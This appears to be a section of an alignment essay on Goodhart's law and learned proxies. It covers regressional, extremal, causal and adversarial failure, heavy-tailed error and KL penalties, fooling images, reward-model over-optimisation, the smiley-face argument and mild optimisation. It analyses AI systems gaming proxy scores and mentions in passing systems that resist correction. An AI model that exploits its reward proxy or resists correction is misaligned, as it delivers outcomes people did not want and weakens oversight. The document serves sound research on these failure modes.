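Scott Garrabrant, who works on AI alignment theory, divided failures under Goodhart's law into four kinds. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes each with simple models.

Regressional failure comes from selecting on a score that is partly error. If someone ranks a million photographs by their "dog" score, the top one probably shows a dog, but part of its lead is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic kind of failure, because no inexact measure can avoid it. It cannot explain the fooling images by itself, because the photographs being ranked include no static.

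In extremal failure, the proxy reaches extreme values only in situations unlike those where people saw it work. Suppose the true value of some quantity $x$ is $x - 0.1x^2$, but all the data lie between 0 and 1. A straight line with a slope of 0.9 fits those data almost perfectly. Someone who trusts the line will keep raising $x$, although the true value peaks at $x = 5$ and has fallen to −20 by $x = 20$. This kind of failure fits fooling images best, because the network's score mostly matches people's judgments of photographs, but the search moves to images unlike photographs.

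Causal failure occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher alters grades without teaching anything. When a camera photographs a dog, the dog causes the pixel values, and these cause the score. A search sets the pixels directly, so a high score no longer requires a dog. The skin cancer classifier that had learned to use rulers could fail in the same way. Among dermatologists' photographs, those with rulers show cancer more often, but adding a ruler to a photograph of a harmless mole raises only the score.

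Manheim and Garrabrant note that these kinds of failure often occur together, and a search over pixels is both extremal and causal. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy. An image prior helps against extremal failure by keeping the search close to familiar pictures. It does not help when a classifier relies on a ruler, because a photograph of a mole next to a ruler is ordinary.

Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals, such as someone who alters a forbidden picture until it passes a filter. Bloom and Nesov explain in *Goodhart's Law* that optimising a proxy gives adversaries a reason to tie their own goal to it. Activation maximisation involves no adversary, because the researcher who chooses the score also runs the search.

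John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, objects to the popular comparison between adversarial examples and Goodhart's law. An attacker looks for an input that the model gets wrong, whereas in the cases that worry alignment researchers, the system looks for an input that maximises some objective and may find a bad one by accident. John_Maxwell also points out that any classifier that makes errors can be attacked. If one model is right 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, the second is right in about ten out of eleven cases where they disagree, so anyone with the better model can find the other's mistakes by looking for disagreements.

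This is a fair objection to using slightly altered photographs as evidence about proxies. It is weaker against fooling images, because the searches that produced them only maximised a score, and many of the researchers had hoped the resulting images would show the object.

### How much value survives selection

Regressional failure is simple enough to calculate. Let the proxy be $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ an independent error, both following a standard bell curve. Value and error then contribute equally to a high score on average, so

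$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U] = \frac{U}{2}$$

The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 3.24. The proxy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the candidate with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 scores about 4.6 but has a true value of about 2.3. Selecting by true value would give about 3.2.

Selecting from more candidates widens the gap between score and value, but it also raises value. The highest-scoring of a million candidates has a score of about 6.9 and a value of about 3.4. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a general formula in which the gain in the proxy grows roughly with $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ for $N$ candidates, and the genuine share of that gain equals the squared correlation between proxy and value. A fixed share of a growing gain also grows, so the formula doesn't support the paper's conclusion that stronger optimisation does not help.

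The result depends on the bell curve. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed and exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for every $x \ge 1$. Its variance is 0.75, so this proxy correlates slightly better with value than the first one, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. The table shows typical results.

| Error | Score, best of 1,000 | Value, best of 1,000 | Score, best of a million | Value, best of a million |
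|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Bell curve | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | 11 | 0.4 | 110 | 0.04 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, picking the highest-scoring candidate from a pool a thousand times larger makes the score ten times higher but removes most of the value. An error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 candidates, but a value above 5 occurs only once in about 3.5 million. A score of 11 is therefore almost certainly due to error, and the candidate's value is close to that of a random candidate.

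*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of distributions, the effect of selecting for ever higher scores depends on the tail of the error, which is the difference between the score and the true value. If the error is independent of the value and has a heavy enough tail compared with it, the expected value returns to the average of unselected candidates. If the error has a light enough tail and the value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit.

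El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They derive a rule of thumb for power-law errors such as the one in the table. If the correlation between proxy and goal is $\rho$, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of candidates than

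$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, one should keep nearly half the candidates, and at 0.99, still 14 per cent. Safely picking the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. A good correlation on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that the highest scores are reliable.

The penalty that keeps a tuned generator close to the original can also fail when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original's scores follow the $1/x^3$ rule, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A tuned version that produces such outputs once in 1,000 times raises its average score by at least 1, with a KL divergence from the original of only about 0.013. Producing outputs that score above a million once in a million times also raises the average by at least 1, with a divergence of about 0.00003. If the scores followed a standard bell curve, the first change would require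 a divergence of about 500. Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed scores always allow solutions like these, which raise the average score with very little divergence, though tuning may not find them.

How strongly a method favours the top scores also matters. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) compares exponential weighting of outputs by their score, which has best-of-$n$ as a limiting case, with a more cautious linear weighting. Rare extreme scores can dominate the result under exponential weighting.

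### Goals that are met or not met

These calculations use a value that can grow without limit, but a picture either shows a dog or does not. Suppose one candidate image in a million shows a dog, showing a dog adds 7 to an image's score, and every score also contains an error.

- If the error follows a standard bell curve, images with dogs outnumber the others by tens of millions to one at a score of 8.
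- If the error exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, a dog makes a high score about 1,100 times as likely, however high the score. Only about one in 900 of the top images shows a dog, and searching harder doesn't change this.
- If the error follows the $1/x^3$ rule, a dog makes a score above 8 about 512 times as likely, but a score above 70 only 1.4 times as likely. The share of dogs falls from one in 2,000 to one in 730,000.

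El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that a plateau like the one in the second case also occurs when the goal takes any value between 0 and 1.

The example suggests that even a crude image prior can make such a difference because it can raise the share of candidates that show a dog without changing the score or its errors. If that share were one in ten instead of one in a million, 99 per cent of the top images in the second case would show dogs. The share among all possible grids of pixels is far below one in a million.

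### Is a classifier's error heavy-tailed?

Strictly speaking, the error in an image classifier's score cannot be heavy-tailed, because there are only finitely many digital images of a given size and so there is a highest score. Kwa and colleagues point out the same for texts of limited length. They call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large values and a heavy-tailed curve describes it well up to its limit.

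The searches described earlier do not settle whether classifiers fit that description, because they show how high a score can go, while a tail describes how often each score occurs among images from some source. The answer also depends on the source, since errors on random photographs and on random pixels could have very different tails.

For language, Kwa and colleagues studied two reward models, which rate answers. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the scores from the larger one, Starling 7B, were close to a bell curve. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the evidence was ambiguous for Starling but suggested a bell curve for the smaller model. The highest-scoring string they found with a gradient-based search was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would have produced a KL divergence of more than 13, and it would have raised the average score by less than 0.03.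 They conclude that the scores are consistent with a light tail, which suggests, but does not prove, that the errors have one too.

If the errors were light-tailed and independent of the value, over-optimisation should not have occurred, yet the gold scores fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa's team think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the value, though they accept that a stronger search might reveal heavy tails. In one of their examples, value follows a bell curve. Only candidates with values between −1 and 1 have any error, and that error follows a wider bell curve. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every value, but the highest scores all go to mediocre candidates because only they have errors that can raise their scores.

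Image classifiers probably resemble this example. Training corrects the score on photographs, so errors there are mostly small, but it doesn't correct the score on other images. An unrestricted search for the highest score will tend to find an image where the errors are largest, even without heavy tails.

Error and value can also pull against each other. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study a value with variance $a$ and an error with variance $b$, both following bell curves, whose covariance is $c$. When one selects for scores above a high threshold $m$, the expected value is about

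$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\; m$$

They assume that value varies more than error, which keeps the fraction positive. If error varies more, the fraction can be negative. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = 0$, each extra point of score adds 0.2 to value. With $c = -1.5$, each extra point reduces value by 0.25. The generator that wrote "sixx" above eight turtles may be a similar case, if the space and effort that went into lettering left less for drawing the right number of animals.

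In another of their examples, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the value is small. In that case, the value falls to zero faster when the tail is lighter, so the thickness of the tail is not a reliable guide without also knowing how error and value are related.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems, because nobody can write down what people want from them. Without such a specification, developers cannot measure a proxy's error or calculate in advance where optimisation turns harmful, so the paper regards the strong form of Goodhart's law as a plausible default.

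The first half of the argument is sound and applies to images too, since nobody has a formula for "shows a dog". The second half is less secure, because not knowing the tail's shape isn't evidence that it is heavy, and the theorems cover particular distributions. Engineers who tune image generators can also find the turning point by looking at the pictures during training. That works only if someone can recognise a bad result and undo it, and Maier and colleagues doubt this is possible for systems capable enough to resist correction.

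### The argument from smiling faces

The best-known argument that a learned concept would fail as a powerful system's goal was a response to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He suggested teaching simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic motive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that such an intelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do and would not mistake a molecule for a smile.

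Yudkowsky replied on 24 August 2008 in a post that *[SEQ RERUN] Magical Categories* summarises as a warning that people underestimate how complex their own categories are. Pictures labelled as smiles, frowns, cats and boats fit a concept that includes molecular smileys just as well as one that excludes them. People exclude them because they know what they want the machine to do, but the pictures do not contain that knowledge, and greater accuracy on the same kind of pictures would not supply it.

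Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains why an optimiser would find the cases where the two concepts differ. It builds on the optimiser's curse, which is the tendency to overestimate the option that looks best. Suppose five actions are each worth 10 dollars, and estimates of their worth are typically off by 2 dollars. Five others each lose 20 dollars, but their estimates are typically off by 100. The estimates are right on average, yet the action with the highest estimate is a losing one about nine times out of ten. Goodhart's Curse is the same effect in a system that maximises a proxy for what people value. It doesn't require harmful intent, because searching for high scores leads the system to cases where the proxy is too high.

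Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The labelled examples fit many different concepts, and training arrives at one of them.
2. The learned score is too high for some outcomes that the examples did not cover.
3. A strong optimiser searches widely enough to find these outcomes.
4. Some of them score higher than anything people actually want.
5. Their true value is low.
6. The system acts on the highest score it finds, and nobody stops it in time.

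The image experiments support the first three premises well. Networks trained on the same photographs relied on different scattered pixels. Their scores were too high for black squares, static and many other images. Changing one pixel at a time was enough to find such images, so a strong optimiser was not needed.

The fourth premise is harder to test. Softmax confidence cannot test it, because photographs and fooling images both reach nearly 100 per cent. The similarity scores of image encoders allow a better comparison, because photographs score further below the maximum. Nearly blank squares scored higher on average than photographs on OpenCLIP, and slightly lower on DINOv3. But these figures compare images found by a search with ordinary photographs, and the premise requires that the absurd image also beat the best recognisable picture that a search could find.

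According to Arbital, nobody has written out convincingly when the curse applies. Garrabrant observed that when the proxy and the true value follow correlated bell curves, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best choice. One clue comes from the smile example, where making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but only a tiny fraction of the number that molecular smileys would allow. Happiness is thus one peak of the smile score, and molecular smileys are a far higher one. A classifier's dog score may similarly have one peak for pictures of dogs and others for patterns that nobody would call a dog.

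The fifth premise holds for unrestricted searches, but low value is not inevitable. A search that uses a robust classifier or Fort and Whitaker's multi-resolution method often ends in a recognisable picture. The sixth premise has no counterpart in the classifier experiments, where a high score only produced an image.

### Faces that look normal

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) uses images of faces to answer Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could ruin the result. Grace replies that human faces could equally be called fragile, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, yet systems that learn faces from data do not leave out the nose. Almost all the faces on a website of generated portraits look normal, and she recalls only one that was made of green goo. A person writing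 down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory leaves out the nose. A system that learns from many examples makes smaller errors, and Grace doubts that small errors in values would be catastrophic.

*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) answers her essay point by point. The objection most relevant to images came from other critics, who argued that she had looked at the wrong kind of output. The portraits are samples of typical faces, but a system pursuing a goal would look for the image with the highest "face" score. The critics expected that image to look nothing like a person.

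Her defenders answered that nobody needs to use a model this way. A diffusion model combines learned information about what images are like with a signal for what the user wants, and a planner could similarly choose among realistic plans. The critics agreed that this keeps the results sensible, but thought a planner that stays close to familiar plans would lose some of the benefit of unfamiliar ones. One critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would draw nightmarish faces if a face classifier guided it.

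Both sides are describing something real, because a model can learn a concept well enough to produce typical examples without learning a score that stays accurate when someone maximises it. However, the critics' prediction about the most face-like image is only partly right, since some restricted searches produce recognisable objects without a generator.

Grace's point about small errors depends on how the errors are measured. Networks make few mistakes on photographs, and more data usually lowers their error rate, but that rate is an average. In the example with ten actions, the estimates have an average error of zero, and the choice still goes wrong because the errors differ so much in size. A close match on typical cases does not limit how large the errors can be on other cases.

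A difference between faces and values also favours the critics. People are excellent at judging whether a picture shows a face, so nearly all the labels are correct, but they are worse at judging whether a complicated plan will turn out well. A score trained on their labels for plans could therefore be high for whatever looks good to them.

### Scores that nobody trained for this use

Cross-entropy training rewards a classifier for labelling photographs correctly, but it doesn't require the highest-scoring images to be sensible. One could argue that searching for fooling images therefore misuses the classifier, and that we can learn little from them about scores that engineers design to be maximised.

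Adversarial training supports the objection, because it searches for the classifier's failures during training, and maximising the resulting classifier's scores often gives recognisable pictures. Experience with image generators counts against the objection. Engineers tune generators to score well on preference scorers and vision-language models, but the tuned generators still produced duplicated limbs, written numbers and oversaturated colours that the scorers failed to penalise.

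Arbital replies that any repair is also a definition, and optimisation will search for errors in it. An obvious repair is to make the system uncertain about its score and have it avoid options where it is uncertain. This protects only if the system is uncertain wherever the score is wrong. The protection disappears if the system becomes confident about a formal target that was never quite what people wanted. Detectors for unfamiliar images have a similar weakness, since a search can raise the detector's score along with the classifier's.

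Repairs can still be useful. Each one can rule out many errors, and some may make the remaining ones too hard to find. ACET, for example, kept confidence on noise low under the search its designers tested. But a repair needs to be tested against the search that will later be run on it.

### Using a concept without seeking its extreme

A system also doesn't have to maximise anything. Grace describes "weak pseudo-agents", which tend to bring about some result without looking for new ways to do so. A household robot could tidy the house reliably by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", and it would not discover a strange arrangement that counts as tidy. She thinks economic pressure might favour such systems because users would rather avoid the side effects of a thorough maximiser, though she accepts that there are also incentives to build more goal-directed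 systems.

In ordinary use, a classifier receives a photograph and returns a label. It doesn't search for the image with the highest dog score. This is why networks with thousands of known fooling images can still sort holiday pictures well.

Tuned generators complicate Grace's distinction. They do not search for a high score when someone asks for a picture. That search took place earlier, during training. The generator that writes numbers instead of drawing the right number of animals learned to do so over many rounds of tuning, and now does it without searching. Grace's argument does not cover this case, because it applies only to systems that were not produced by optimising the result. Developers who wanted the safety of a weak pseudo-agent would have to limit the search in training as well as in use.

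Another option is to search only partially. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies an idealised agent that maximises a proxy reward. It proves that a capable enough agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of detail. It also proves that, for any given amount of detail, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent improves on the status quo. The second result fits the experience with early stopping, but it does not identify that proxy or how limited the agent must be.

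Arbital lists two related proposals, mild optimisation and staying close to examples that people have approved, and warns that an optimiser could exploit a flaw in the definition of "mild" or "close". John_Maxwell mentions the simplest version, choosing the labelled example with the best label. For images, this means answering a request for a dog with a photograph from the training set. The method avoids static but can't produce anything new, and for actions it fails when the circumstances differ from those in the examples.

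### What carries over from images

Softmax is the first of three features of the image experiments that make the failures unusually easy to produce. It lets a search raise one probability by lowering the other logits. A reward model that gives each answer a single number has no such competition between classes. The failures do not depend on softmax, though, because searches on the similarity scores of image encoders succeeded without it.

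A search over pixels also has great freedom, because it can set every number in the image independently, test the result in a fraction of a second and follow an exact gradient. Text is harder to search because tokens change in whole steps, which may be one reason the search by Kwa and colleagues found so little. Plans are more restricted still. A system can write down any plan, but it can only bring about outcomes that are physically possible for it, and testing a plan takes time. But there are far too many possible texts and plans to check them all, so a failed search is weak evidence about what a stronger one would find.

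A third peculiarity of adversarial examples is that the change must be too small to notice. This limit matters for security because an attacker wants the picture to look unaltered. It has little to do with proxies in general, where a system may move as far from its starting point as its search allows. Explanations based on many tiny changes adding up therefore apply less well to other proxies than the finding that scores are unreliable far from the data.

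Several parts of this problem do not depend on images and should apply to any score that a model learns from examples. A finite set of labels does not determine the score on other inputs, tests on similar examples measure its average error, and selecting for high scores favours inputs where the error is large. How serious this becomes depends on how freely the system can search and how error relates to value. Experiments on images cannot measure either of these for a score that rates plans.

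Images make the problem look easier than it may be elsewhere, because anyone can see within a second that a patch of static is not a dog and discard it without harm. Someone judging a business strategy or a medical treatment might wait years to learn whether a high score was deserved.
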